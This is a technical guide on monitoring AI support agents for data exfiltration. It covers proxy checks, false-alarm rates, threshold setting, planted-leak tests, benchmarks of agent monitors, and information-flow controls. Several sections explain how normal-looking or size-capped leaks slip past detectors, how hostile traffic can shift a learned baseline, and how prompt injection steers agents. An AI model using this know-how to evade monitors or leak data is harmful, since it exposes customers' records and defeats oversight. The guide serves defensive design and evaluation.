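The proxy can start with the checks that are quick and give a clear answer, and leave the slow or uncertain ones for the requests that remain:

1. Check the host and the receiving account, and block any that the operator hasn't approved.
2. Check the fields against the saved schema, and reject requests that don't fit.
3. Decode Base64 and unpack compressed data, then search for the agent's own credentials, canaries, card numbers and other customers' details.
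4. Compare the size, the characters in each field and the running total of new data with the baseline.
5. Check the purpose and origin of requests that the fourth step flags, and of all requests from jobs that have read confidential documents.

In the example, the first step stops the update to notes.example, and the second stops the extra field and the 97 customer records. The third step finds the card number. The kettle comment reaches the fifth step, where the origin check would hold it because the job had read the recall plan.

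When an early step blocks a request, the proxy should still run the content search before discarding the body. The schema can stop the 97 records without showing what they are, but exact matching can identify the customers whose data someone tried to take. Alerts from the baseline can also improve the content search. Sabir and colleagues suggest using attacks found by learned detectors to update the signatures. For example, if an unusually long comment contains a supplier's price list, the operator can fingerprint the list so the third step recognises further copies.

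## Setting thresholds, handling alerts and judging the detector

Exfiltration is so rare that false alarms can outnumber real leaks many times over, even if the detector rarely makes a mistake. The operator needs to estimate how many alerts to expect and how many will be real, and decide how the proxy should respond to each.

### Why most alerts are false

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are real exfiltration. It depends on the false positive rate, the detection rate (the share of harmful requests that the detector flags) and how common harmful requests are:

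precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

true alerts = harmful requests × detection rate

false alerts = harmless requests × false positive rate

Suppose the company's 100 support agents send 200,000 ticket updates a day, two of which are harmful. If the detector flags 90% of harmful updates and 0.0419% of harmless ones, it raises an average of 1.8 true alerts and 84 false ones a day. The precision is 1.8 / 85.8, or 2.1%, so an analyst has to check about 47 false alerts for every true one.

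This example uses the false positive rate that Kruegel and Vigna measured on Google's logs, where it meant 4,944 alerts a day. They call this an initial result because they had chosen the settings for the much quieter university servers. They suggest that one or two full-time employees could go through the alerts by hand. In an eight-hour day, one person would have about six seconds per alert. That may be enough to dismiss a web address pasted into a search box, but not to open a ticket and compare the agent's comment with the customer's message.

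People often overlook how rare an event is when they interpret a positive test, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among healthy people far outnumber the real cases.

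He then applies the same calculation to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions a day that affect ten records each. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate has to be as low as one in 100,000 for 66% of the alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. Precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. In the support example, catching every leak would raise precision from 2.1% to 2.3%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 4.1%.

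Computer security had no experiments on how many false alarms people will tolerate, so Axelsson turned to studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. On that evidence, analysts using a detector with a precision of 2.1% would learn to close alerts without reading them.

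The figure of two harmful updates a day is an assumption, and a company that has never looked for leaks cannot know its own figure. With one leak every ten days, the precision would be about 0.1%. But the operator can measure the number of false alerts directly, so this number is a better starting point for choosing a threshold.

### Choosing a threshold

An operator can set the threshold from the number of alerts the team can check. If each check takes ten minutes, an analyst with about three and a half hours a day can check roughly 20 alerts. For 200,000 updates a day, that means a false positive rate of 0.01%, or a threshold at the 99.99th percentile.

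The table shows how this choice affects the size test, using the lognormal sizes from the earlier comparison of length rules. The precision column assumes that the detector still catches 90% of leaks, which is reasonable only if nearly all leaks exceed the cut-off.

| False positive rate | Size cut-off | False alerts a day | Precision | Extra customer records that fit in an average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
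| 0.1% | 1,430 bytes | 200 | 0.9% | 8 |
| 0.0419% | 1,540 bytes | 84 | 2.1% | 9 |
| 0.01% | 1,715 bytes | 20 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 2,000 bytes | 2 | 47% | 13 |

In this example, raising the cut-off from 1,430 to 1,715 bytes removes 180 false alerts a day and lets only two more customer records through. The sizes of real comments probably have a longer tail, so the cut-off would have to rise further to remove as many false alerts.

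High percentiles also need a lot of training data. Two weeks of updates from 100 agents include 280 requests above the 99.99th percentile, but two weeks from one agent include about three. Copies of the same agent that use the same tool should therefore share a profile.

The operator can set thresholds that give endpoints different false positive rates. For example, the operator can accept a larger share of the alerts from the endpoint for ticket comments, because strangers can read what the agent writes there.

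A detector's AUROC helps little in choosing a threshold, because it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. Abbasi and colleagues describe a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At the threshold they set in training, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions contained a successful attack. If 0.1% of sessions did, 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

### Grouping alerts by job

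An analyst usually investigates a job as a whole, so the detector can combine all the alerts from one job. Suppose each job writes two ticket updates, so there are 100,000 jobs a day. If the 84 false alarms occur at random, nearly all of them fall in different jobs, and combining them barely reduces the number of alerts to investigate.

In practice, false alarms often come in pairs, for example when the agent quotes the same error log in both of a job's updates. If they all did, the analyst would have 42 harmless jobs to check and the precision would double to 4.1%. But if both harmful updates also belonged to one job, there would be only one real case to find, and the precision would fall to 2.3%.

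Grouping is more useful for finding leaks that the agent spreads over several requests. If the detector has a 30% chance of flagging each of five harmful updates independently, it has an 83% chance of flagging at least one. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a proxy that blocks requests can stop a larger share of jobs than of requests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that one detector that searches the replies from an agent's tools for hidden instructions flagged 0.9% of harmless replies and would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. Another flagged 30.1% and would have stopped 69.1%. An operator who plans to block requests should therefore measure how many jobs would fail, as well as how many requests the detector flags.

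A single cause can also trigger alerts across many jobs. For example, when a new version of the ticket tool adds a field, the structure test may raise thousands of alerts. Grouping them by endpoint and field lets an analyst resolve them with one decision, but someone should still check that the new field is part of the official release.

### Requiring two signals

The detector can raise far fewer false alarms if it requires two signs of a leak before raising an alert. Besides the size test, it could check whether a job looks up a customer other than the one assigned to it. Suppose 1% of harmless jobs and 90% of harmful ones do this. If the two signals are independent, false alarms fall from 84 a day to 0.84. The detector then finds 81% of the harmful updates, or 1.62 a day, and its precision rises from 2.1% to 66%.

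This result depends heavily on the signals being independent in harmless traffic. When the agent merges duplicate accounts, for instance, it looks up two customers and writes a long comment explaining the merge. If 20% of the harmless updates flagged for size came from such jobs, 17 false alarms a day would remain and the precision would be only about 9%. The operator can check the logs for this by counting how often the second signal appears among harmless updates flagged for size. A share well above 1% shows that the signals are related.

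The length, character and grammar tests are a poor combination because one harmless cause can trigger all three. For example, a web address pasted into a search box is unusually long, has unusual characters and may break the learned grammar.

Two steps that commonly occur together are also weak evidence of exfiltration. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that flags an agent when it retrieves something from its memory and then sends a message. Across 13 models, the detector flagged 52% to 58% of harmless sessions in the settings that involved memory. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails its team performs the same operations as one that recalls a secret and emails a stranger. The detector didn't use the recipient's address, which is the only thing that distinguishes the two cases.

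Requiring two signals also lets through any leak that produces only one, such as an ordinary-looking ticket update sent to a stranger's account. The operator should therefore require a second signal only when the first is weak, such as unusual length, and let an unknown account or a forbidden field trigger a response by itself.

### Snowflake's review of flagged sessions

The cloud data company Snowflake has published what its reviewers found when they investigated alerts about its own AI agents. Its detector reads whole sessions, including the user's request, the agent's plan, the tool calls and their results. The reviewers examined 610 sessions that it had flagged:

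| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved case proved to be real, only 8% of the alerts would have been correct. Most of the authorised work, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, resembled an attack in its mechanics. Snowflake concludes that neither the type of activity nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context.

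Snowflake cautions that these figures don't represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The detector also looks for cyber misuse in general, not just exfiltration. A support agent seldom has a reason to scan a network or test permissions, so a similar detector might raise fewer false alarms on its sessions. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many leaks the detector missed.

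In a companion post, Snowflake describes a trial on about 12,000 agent sessions by its engineering staff. The detector flagged three users. One flag was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for everyone in a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms triggered by ordinary software development. A separate trial covered about 6,000 sessions by authorised security testers. The detector initially found risky activity by every tester, but it raised no alerts once it accounted for their permitted scope.

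Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 sessions a day and reports that it flags fewer than 36 of them (0.2%). The company plans to sell the detector, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Still, the trial with the security testers suggests that listing in each alert the customer and task that the company assigned to the job would be a practical way to reduce false alarms for the support agents. The analyst could then see immediately whether the agent had a reason to send the data.

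A language model could make the initial check, but it may be too suspicious. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five leading models on operating-system logs. In one exfiltration test, the models found between one and five of the five planted cases, with 1 to 15 false positives in 16,448 log lines. Several did well, but in other investigations the models often mistook harmless activity for attacks. They reacted strongly to odd names and large volumes of activity, which also commonly cause false alarms from anomaly detectors. If the reviewing model reads the ticket comment, it may also encounter an attacker's instructions. It is safer to use the model's answer to rank alerts than to close them automatically.

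### Log, alert, hold or block

The proxy can respond to a suspicious request in four ways:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What happens to a real leak | Suitable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | A little storage | The data leaves, and someone may find the record later | A slightly long comment |
| Alert | An analyst's time | The data leaves, but an analyst may stop further requests | An unusual running total across jobs |
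| Hold for approval | A delay for the customer and work for the approver | The data stays inside unless the approver makes a mistake | A very long comment, or a comment from a job that read a confidential document |
| Block | A failed update and perhaps a failed job | The data stays inside | An unlisted host, an unknown account or a forbidden field |

The operator can log weak signals even if many are false alarms, and use them later to investigate stronger ones. But logging alone is a poor response to a signal that is probably real, because the agent can keep sending data. Blocking needs the lowest false positive rate because nobody checks the decision before the job fails. It suits rules that the company can state exactly.

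*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the choice between responding to every alarm, which is expensive when most are false, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. It proposes policies of waiting before responding. Waiting can be dangerous with exfiltration, because the operator cannot recall a request that has left. Holding the request at the proxy gives the operator time to look for further evidence before any of its data leaves.

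Holding requests works only if someone reviews them promptly. If nobody is on duty at 3 a.m., a customer may wait until morning. If the approver doesn't respond, the proxy should reject the request or keep holding it, since releasing it after a timeout would let an attacker succeed by acting at night. Approvers may also get used to clicking "yes" if 98% of held requests are harmless. The approval form should show the passage, field or account that triggered the hold, so the approver has something specific to judge.

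A detector with low precision can still be a good investment. At ten minutes per alert, checking the 86 daily alerts in the original example would take about 14 hours. If analysts cost $50 an hour, the company would spend about $400 for each leak found. That may be cheap compared with losing customer records. However, the calculation assumes that analysts examine the 86th alert as carefully as the first, and Axelsson's evidence from control rooms suggests that they wouldn't.

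### Testing on replayed traffic and planted leaks

A test has to measure how often the detector raises false alarms on normal traffic and how often it catches real transfers. The operator can train the profiles on four weeks of traffic, use the following week to set the thresholds and keep the next two weeks for the test. The split should follow the calendar, because a random split can put updates from the same job in both the training and the test data. If the operator changes a threshold after seeing the test results, the detector needs a new test period.

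The test period should include some harmless change, such as month-end billing or a product recall. Axelsson criticises a well-known US military evaluation partly on these grounds. Detection rates fell sharply when the evaluators introduced unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms didn't rise. He suspects this was because the background traffic stayed much the same, so the detectors weren't tested on new harmless behaviour.

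Replaying traffic requires the full request bodies, which the proxy normally discards. The operator can either store them encrypted for the test period or run the detector on live traffic without letting it block anything. Someone then has to check every alert, because traffic that the operator assumes is harmless may contain a real leak.

A short test can't establish a very low false positive rate. If the detector raises no false alarms in N harmless requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% therefore takes at least 300,000 requests. A fleet of 100 support agents sends that many in a day and a half, but a single agent would need five months. Canale and Soulis tested their tool on nine harmless workloads, and it flagged none of them. By the exact version of this calculation, its true false positive rate could still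 be as high as 28%. They acknowledge that their precision figures describe the experiment and not a wider population.

For the detection rate, the operator can plant transfers of fake customer records and collect them on a server or account that the company controls. It is better to make the real agent send them through the real tool than to add bytes to old logs, since the tool may change the format or reject the request. The sizes should range from one small secret to a bulk leak:

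| Planted transfer in an average update | Body size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-character password | 660 bytes | Testing the search for known credentials |
| 5 customer records | 1,120 bytes | Testing leaks below the size cut-off |
| 15 customer records | 2,120 bytes | Testing leaks just above the size cut-off |
| 300 customer records | 30,620 bytes | Confirming that bulk leaks trigger a response |
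| 300 customer records over 60 updates | 1,120 bytes each | Testing the running total |

The operator should repeat each transfer with different tickets and through different routes, including an extra field and an unfamiliar account. Thirty repetitions give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the detector finds 27, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%.

The test should also include harmless requests that resemble leaks, such as long email threads, batches of closed tickets and scanned invoices. At an attack rate of 2%, Abbasi and colleagues' example detector had a precision of 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult ones like these. The operator should therefore measure the false positive rate on the natural mix of traffic and report the difficult cases separately.

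Results for each endpoint are more informative than one overall figure. Suppose the operator plants 90 leaks in order lookups and 10 passwords in ticket comments. A detector that finds every lookup leak but none of the passwords has an overall detection rate of 90%, although it does not protect credentials in comments.

### Measuring the data lost before detection

A detector may eventually find every leak, but only after most of the data has left. The test should record when the first stolen byte left, when the alert appeared, when the transfer stopped and how many bytes had been sent by then.

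Suppose a support agent starts sending the 300 customer records in 60 updates, at one update a minute. The job has the budget of 5,000 new bytes described earlier, so the fifth update triggers a response. The amount lost depends on what the proxy does:

| Response to the fifth update | Customer records lost | Bytes of records lost |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy blocks it and all later updates from the job | 20 | 2,000 |
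| The proxy sends an alert, and an analyst stops the job ten minutes later | 75 | 7,500 |
| The proxy sends an alert, and an analyst reads it the next morning | 300 | 30,000 |

All three setups detect the leak on the fifth update, so they would have the same detection rate. With an alert, the analyst's response time can matter more than a small improvement in the detector.

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) includes similar measures in a proposed test for AI systems that investigate attacks. The systems receive network recordings and computer logs and must determine whether exfiltration occurred, when it started, how much data left, and which machines and protocols were involved. An operator can use the same questions to judge whether an alert contains enough information to investigate.

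### What current benchmarks measure

Recent benchmarks cover parts of the problem, but their headline scores don't show how well a detector would perform on a company's own outgoing requests. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In the tests that mixed harmful and harmless examples, between 16% and 86% of the examples were attacks or anomalies. None of the eleven varied that share, so they couldn't measure how precision changes as attacks become rare. Six didn't test on a second benchmark or data source.

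Their own results for AlignmentCheck, which compares an agent's actions with the user's request, show why it matters to test a monitor on a second benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model and an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift. With the open model, its precision was 9.6% on AgentDojo and 7.3% on AgentDrift. An operator who saw only the 32% figure might expect far fewer false alarms than the monitor would produce elsewhere.

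False positive rates can also change between types of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool replies in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. The paper's detectors ranked in roughly the same order on both benchmarks, so a benchmark may help an operator choose which detectors to try, but it can't replace a measurement on local traffic.

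The operator should repeat that measurement whenever an agent gets new tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from their example detector, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold. In other tests with unfamiliar tools, they reset thresholds using unlabeled traffic. This reduced the number of alerts, but one detector then found only 12% to 27% of the attacks. A return to the usual number of alerts therefore does not prove that the detector is working again.

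### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue in *Outside the Closed World* that companies rarely used machine learning to detect network intrusions, despite years of academic research, because the task is unusually difficult for it. Machine learning works best when new cases resemble earlier examples, as with a spam filter trained on both spam and normal email. An anomaly detector learns mainly from normal traffic and has to treat anything unfamiliar as a possible attack, even though harmless traffic constantly includes unfamiliar things.

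Sommer and Paxson also point out that an online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a security team has to investigate each false alarm, and a missed attack may do serious damage. Even a correct anomaly alert shows only that something is unusual. The analyst still has to work out what it means, a problem they call the semantic gap. Realistic testing is hard because network traffic varies enormously and organisations seldom share recordings that contain private data.

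Sommer and Paxson recommend giving a machine-learning detector a narrow task, knowing which attacks it should find and examining why it succeeds or fails.

A support agent's ticket tool fits this advice much better than an open network. The tool sends three known fields to one server under one account, and 100 agents produce 200,000 examples a day. The semantic gap is smaller because an alert can show the forbidden field or the unfamiliar account. The operator also controls the agent and the tool, so it can plant realistic leaks fairly easily.

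However, a narrow tool doesn't make exfiltration more common, so the detector still needs a low false positive rate. Tools that accept free text also have much of the variation that Sommer and Paxson describe, as the false alarms from Google's search box show. Agents that browse the web or run arbitrary commands produce traffic more like that of the open network, and the engineering agents that Snowflake monitored may do so too.

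The argument for narrow tools is based more on these differences than on measured results, but an operator can test it by comparing false alerts across endpoints. If the order lookup produces two false alerts a day and a command tool produces 80, the operator can let the proxy hold unusual lookups for approval. For the command tool, the same anomaly score may be useful only as a log entry, and the operator would have to rely on restricting the tool's destinations and keeping secrets where it can't access them.

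## What the detector misses when a request is made to look normal

The operator can measure how often the detector catches known kinds of leaks by planting test transfers, but can't use them to count the disguised requests it has already missed, because a request that resembles normal traffic raises no alert. The operator can still estimate how much data could leave in such requests and compare that with the size of the data the company needs to protect.

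### Why the detector can't separate matching requests

A detector that measures only size, structure and destination cannot distinguish two requests that match on all three. Suppose two ticket updates each have a 620-byte body and the usual fields, and both go to the usual account. One confirms a refund, while the other includes several strangers' addresses in ordinary sentences. The operator can flag both or neither, and a rule that flags both also flags a large share of the day's harmless updates.

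The same limit applies to detection rates. If shaped requests have the same mix of sizes, fields and destinations as harmless ones, the detector flags the same share of each. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it catches one shaped request in 10,000. If the two kinds of traffic differ slightly, the limit is:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + d

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two rates that any rule based on these measurements can achieve. If d is 5%, the detector finds at most 5.01% of the shaped requests. A better algorithm can't exceed this limit, but it can be raised by adding a measurement, such as a log of the customers that each job looked up, which might distinguish the two updates above.

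Borders and Prakash accepted a similar limit in 2008. They called searching for hidden sensitive data in web traffic "an impossible task in the general case" and chose instead to measure and restrict the volume of such data.

### How much can leave under the size cut-off

The support agent's ticket updates average 620 bytes, and the three-deviation cut-off is 1,160 bytes. An average update can therefore carry 540 extra bytes without failing the size test. Over 2,000 updates, this comes to 1.08 MB a day:

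| What leaves | Size | Updates needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-character key | 40 bytes | 1 | One update |
| 300 customer records | 30 kB | 56 | 40 minutes |
| 2,400 customer records | 240 kB | 445 | About 5 hours |
| A million customer records | 100 MB | 185,000 | 3 months |
| The weights of a large model | 1 TB | 1.9 billion | About 2,500 years |

The table assumes that the agent misuses every update, works around the clock and writes to tickets that the recipient can read. The daily amount could be about twice as high if the agent also replaced its usual comments with data. A limit on the daily total would catch most of the extra bytes, but not data written in place of ordinary comments.

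The amount also depends on how much of the traffic an attacker can influence. A customer who sends hidden instructions affects only the jobs that read them. If these are 1% of jobs, the extra data falls to 10,800 bytes a day, or 108 customer records. A compromised ticket tool can affect every update. If all 100 of the company's support agents use it, the daily amount rises to 108 MB, and sending a terabyte takes 25 years instead of 2,500.

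An endpoint whose request sizes vary more offers far less protection. The support agent's calls to its language model have a standard deviation of 60,000 bytes, so a three-deviation cut-off allows an average call to carry 180,000 extra bytes. At 2,000 calls a day, the agent could send 360 MB a day, or a terabyte in under eight years. A hundred such agents could send a terabyte in 28 days. The long times in the table therefore depend on the endpoint's request sizes varying little, as well as on the asset being large.

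The size test protects an asset well if exfiltrating the data would take longer than the data stays valuable, or longer than the company needs to discover the leak by other means. On the ticket endpoint, this covers model weights and probably a complete customer database, but not a key, a confidential date or a few customers' details. For keys, the operator has to rely on exact matching, short-lived credentials and keeping the real key out of the agent's reach.

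### What the designers of older detectors conceded

Borders and Prakash list a weakness for five of Web Tap's filters. An attacker could avoid some of these filters by knowing their thresholds, and others by knowing the user's habits. The researchers concede that Web Tap has difficulty detecting a program that closely copies the traffic of a legitimate site. They also point out that data can leave through approved sites, for example if an attacker takes over one of their servers.

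Borders and Prakash claim only that a program that copies a normal site's requests can't send much data and can't be certain of escaping detection. If the site it copies sometimes causes a false alarm, the program will cause a real one. They therefore recommend setting thresholds low enough to allow some false positives. An operator who raises a threshold until harmless traffic never triggers it removes this uncertainty for the attacker. But this advice is hard to follow in a large fleet, where even a very low false positive rate can produce more alerts than analysts can check.

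They also suggest giving groups of sites different quotas, with higher limits for trusted sites that people use often. For the support agent, the ticket service needs a large quota, while the endpoint for changing delivery addresses, which is used three times a day, could have a very small one. The busiest endpoint then has the most room for hidden data, so this works best if that endpoint also has the strictest checks on accounts and fields.

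Keeping the thresholds secret helps, but the operator shouldn't depend on it. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, assume that an attacker knows the detection method and the current baseline. They argue that anyone who can observe the same application's traffic can learn roughly the same baseline. A compromised ticket tool could do this because it handles every update. A customer who sees only their own tickets would estimate the baseline much less accurately.

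### How far hostile data can move a baseline

If the detector keeps relearning from new traffic, an attacker may be able to change what counts as normal. Kloft and Laskov analyse this for a simple detector that flags anything more than a fixed distance from the average of its training data. The attacker can add data but can't alter or delete old data. The detector learns only from data it accepts as normal, so each hostile request can move the average only slightly.

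The result depends on how much old data the detector keeps. Suppose it starts with n training requests and then accepts i hostile ones, with no harmless requests in between. The greatest possible shift, measured in radii, is:

- **Keeping all data:** ln(1 + i/n)
- **Keeping a fixed number of requests:** i/n, if the detector removes old data at random or replaces an average point

For the ticket updates, the radius is the 540 bytes between the mean and the cut-off. The detector trains on 28,000 requests, or two weeks of updates. Moving the mean by two radii takes 56,000 hostile requests if the training window has a fixed size, and at least 179,000 if the detector keeps every request. But a detector that keeps every request also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes, such as a new model that writes longer comments.

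A limit on the attacker's share of the traffic gives much stronger protection. If a share ν of the training requests is hostile, the average shift can never exceed ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. Harmless requests keep pulling the centre back, and eventually the two effects balance. The limits for the ticket updates would be:

| Hostile share of training requests | Greatest average shift | Change in the mean size |
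|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 radii | 5 bytes |
| 5% | 0.05 radii | 28 bytes |
| 20% | 0.25 radii | 135 bytes |
| 50% | 1 radius | 540 bytes |

This proof assumes that harmless traffic keeps its original average and that the detector goes on accepting all of it. In practice, a shifted baseline starts to reject some harmless requests, which leaves the attacker with a larger share of the data it learns from. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to an earlier safe baseline and stops relearning for a while. The greatest average shift is then:

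(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With a hostile share of 5% and a false positive limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, or 31 bytes. To enforce the limit, the operator can hold back new training data for a day, say, until there is enough to measure the false positive rate reliably.

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between about 5.5% and 15% of the traffic to succeed, depending on the attack. For one attack, they calculated 15.2%, and in a simulation that attack failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

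All 20 attacks were already close to the baseline, at most 0.18 radii outside it. A 1,700-byte ticket update is a full radius outside, so an attacker would need to control half the traffic to make it look normal. The proof also assumes a fixed radius. A size profile that relearns its standard deviation as well as its mean could move further, because the attacker's long requests would also widen the accepted range.

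The operator can keep the hostile share low by limiting how much each customer contributes to the training data. This doesn't help against a compromised tool that alters every request, because the hostile share is 100% and the formula sets no limit. The operator then has to rely on the earlier rule of relearning only after a known change, which causes some extra false alarms.

### Normal-looking leaks without an attacker

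Older tunnelling programs had to imitate traffic from other sources, but a language model already writes ordinary comments as part of its work. A comment that contains a secret can therefore have the usual length, fields and vocabulary without being specially disguised.

An agent can also leak data during a routine task with no attacker involved. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which agents shared more than they should have during such tasks. Instructions to protect privacy reduced this oversharing but didn't eliminate it, even with leading models. The researchers count paraphrases and inferences as disclosure, along with confirming or denying a sensitive fact. An agent can also reveal something by editing one entry in a document and leaving another alone.

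Nobody designed such a leak to look normal, as with the advice to wait before buying another kettle, but the detector misses it for the same reason it misses deliberately disguised requests. Checking incoming messages for signs of an attack wouldn't help either.

A company also has more control over its agents' requests than over its staff's browsing. It can decide which tools the agents have, what inputs those tools accept and what data each job can read, but it can't easily redesign every website its staff use. The remedies below limit what data a normal-looking request can carry, so they work even if the detector doesn't recognise the request as exfiltration.

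### Budgets, narrower fields and fixed templates

An outbound budget limits the total loss from requests that pass every other test. If the proxy allows 5,000 new bytes a week to each customer, one customer would need at least 48 weeks to collect 2,400 records of 100 bytes each. However, customers with long disputes would stop receiving updates until someone raised their limit.

Allowing fewer values in each field reduces how much data a request can carry. If the ticket service wrote each comment from a fixed template, and the support agent chose only the status (one of four) and the outcome (one of 32), the agent's choices would convey at most 2 + 5 = 7 bits per update.

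At 7 bits per update, 2,000 updates a day can carry 1,750 bytes, about 1/600 of the 1.08 MB that can pass under the size cut-off. Sending the 2,400 customer records would take 137 days instead of five hours. A key of 40 Base64 characters, at 6 bits each, would need 35 updates. A job normally writes at most three updates, so the key would have to be spread over at least 12 jobs.

The drawback of templates is that some cases don't fit one. If 10% of updates still use free text, those 200 updates can carry 108,000 extra bytes a day without exceeding the size cut-off, over 60 times as much as a full day of templates can. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from the free-text updates.

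### Approval for sensitive requests

The operator can require approval for the free-text exceptions. If each takes a minute to check, 200 a day take more than three hours, and customers wait longer for a reply. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers can also manipulate the approvers. An approver can recognise a stranger's address in a comment, but may not know that an ordinary sentence reveals a secret plan.

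Approving a particular request is safer than giving the agent a general permission. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to the exact tool call, including its arguments. If the agent later changes the recipient or the text, it needs a new approval. For the support agent, the approval form could also list the records the job has read, so the approver knows what the comment might reveal.

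### Keeping private data away from untrusted text

The most reliable way to stop an agent from leaking a record is to keep the record out of its context. If each support job can read only the assigned customer's data, a hidden instruction from that customer can't make the agent leak anyone else's. The ticket service can enforce this with a credential that gives access to only that customer's data and expires when the job ends. Jobs that merge accounts or investigate fraud need wider access, so they should go to a separate agent that never reads customers' messages directly.

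Some tasks need both private data and untrusted text. Information-flow control handles these tasks by labeling data and checking the labels before each tool call. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, uses one label to list who may read the data and another to record whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result.

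Suppose Anna Berg and the support team may read her order, and the product and support teams may read the recall plan. Once a job has read both, only the support team may receive anything based on them. FIDES would block a comment to Anna that hints at the recall, however the agent words it. It would also block "Your refund is on its way", because the label covers everything the agent writes after reading the plan.

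FIDES reduces this problem by storing restricted data in variables. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the agent needs information from the contents, a separate model with no tools can read them and return a limited answer. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit, a choice from a list conveys a few bits, and free text has no fixed limit. The operator can let the agent act on a short answer but not on free text from the same source.

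Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's tasks, using the model GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none did, according to the researchers' manual review. The cost was a lower rate of completed tasks, even when there was no attack:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
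| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks alone stopped the attacks, and the variables recovered some of the lost tasks, except in travel. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models might lose fewer tasks than the table suggests. But many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

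The support agent has the same difficulty, because its job is to act on messages from strangers. One solution is to have a separate model read each message and choose one of 16 request types. The agent then receives only 4 bits, too few for a detailed instruction. A hostile message could still make the model choose the wrong type, and a person would have to handle requests that fit none of the types.

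Kravchenko and colleagues address jobs that get stuck after reading restricted data. Their system checks in advance how a tool call would change the labels. It can also start a temporary copy of the agent to read the data and return an answer in a fixed format, which leaves the main agent's labels unchanged. Across their tests, the protected agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. By the earlier 3/N rule, the true success rate of similar attacks could be as high as about 0.2%.

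Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal to stop people from obtaining private data through ordinary conversation. It labels each record by owner and checks every attempt to write or share data, even if the agent detects no privacy issue. A separate model, which doesn't read the conversation, compares the proposed text with the protected records. In tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences.

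That is a much smaller loss than with FIDES, but the two systems were evaluated on different tests and protect against different things. FlowSeal isn't designed to protect against prompt injection or compromised tools. It also relies on a language model for its final comparison, so it may miss a reworded fact.

Labels must also stay attached to data that an agent saves for later. If one support job writes a confidential detail into a shared note, the next job may read the note with no record of where the detail came from. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run, and proposes storing them with each memory entry. *SPA* (2026) also carries labels from one user request to the next, and reports that strong enforcement still reduces the number of tasks completed.

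Giving a whole session its strictest label is safe but can make an interactive agent almost unusable. *AgentKernel* (2026) instead labels each item separately, and accepts the risk that the system will misjudge an item's sources and give it too weak a label.

Even with correct labels, an agent can leak small amounts of information through its actions. The guarantee in FIDES covers data that the agent copies or processes into a message, but not what someone can infer from which tools it calls, in what order or when. If the agent updates a ticket only when a customer's name is on a confidential list, the update reveals one bit. Costa and colleagues decided against preventing such leaks because they would have had to forbid almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret.
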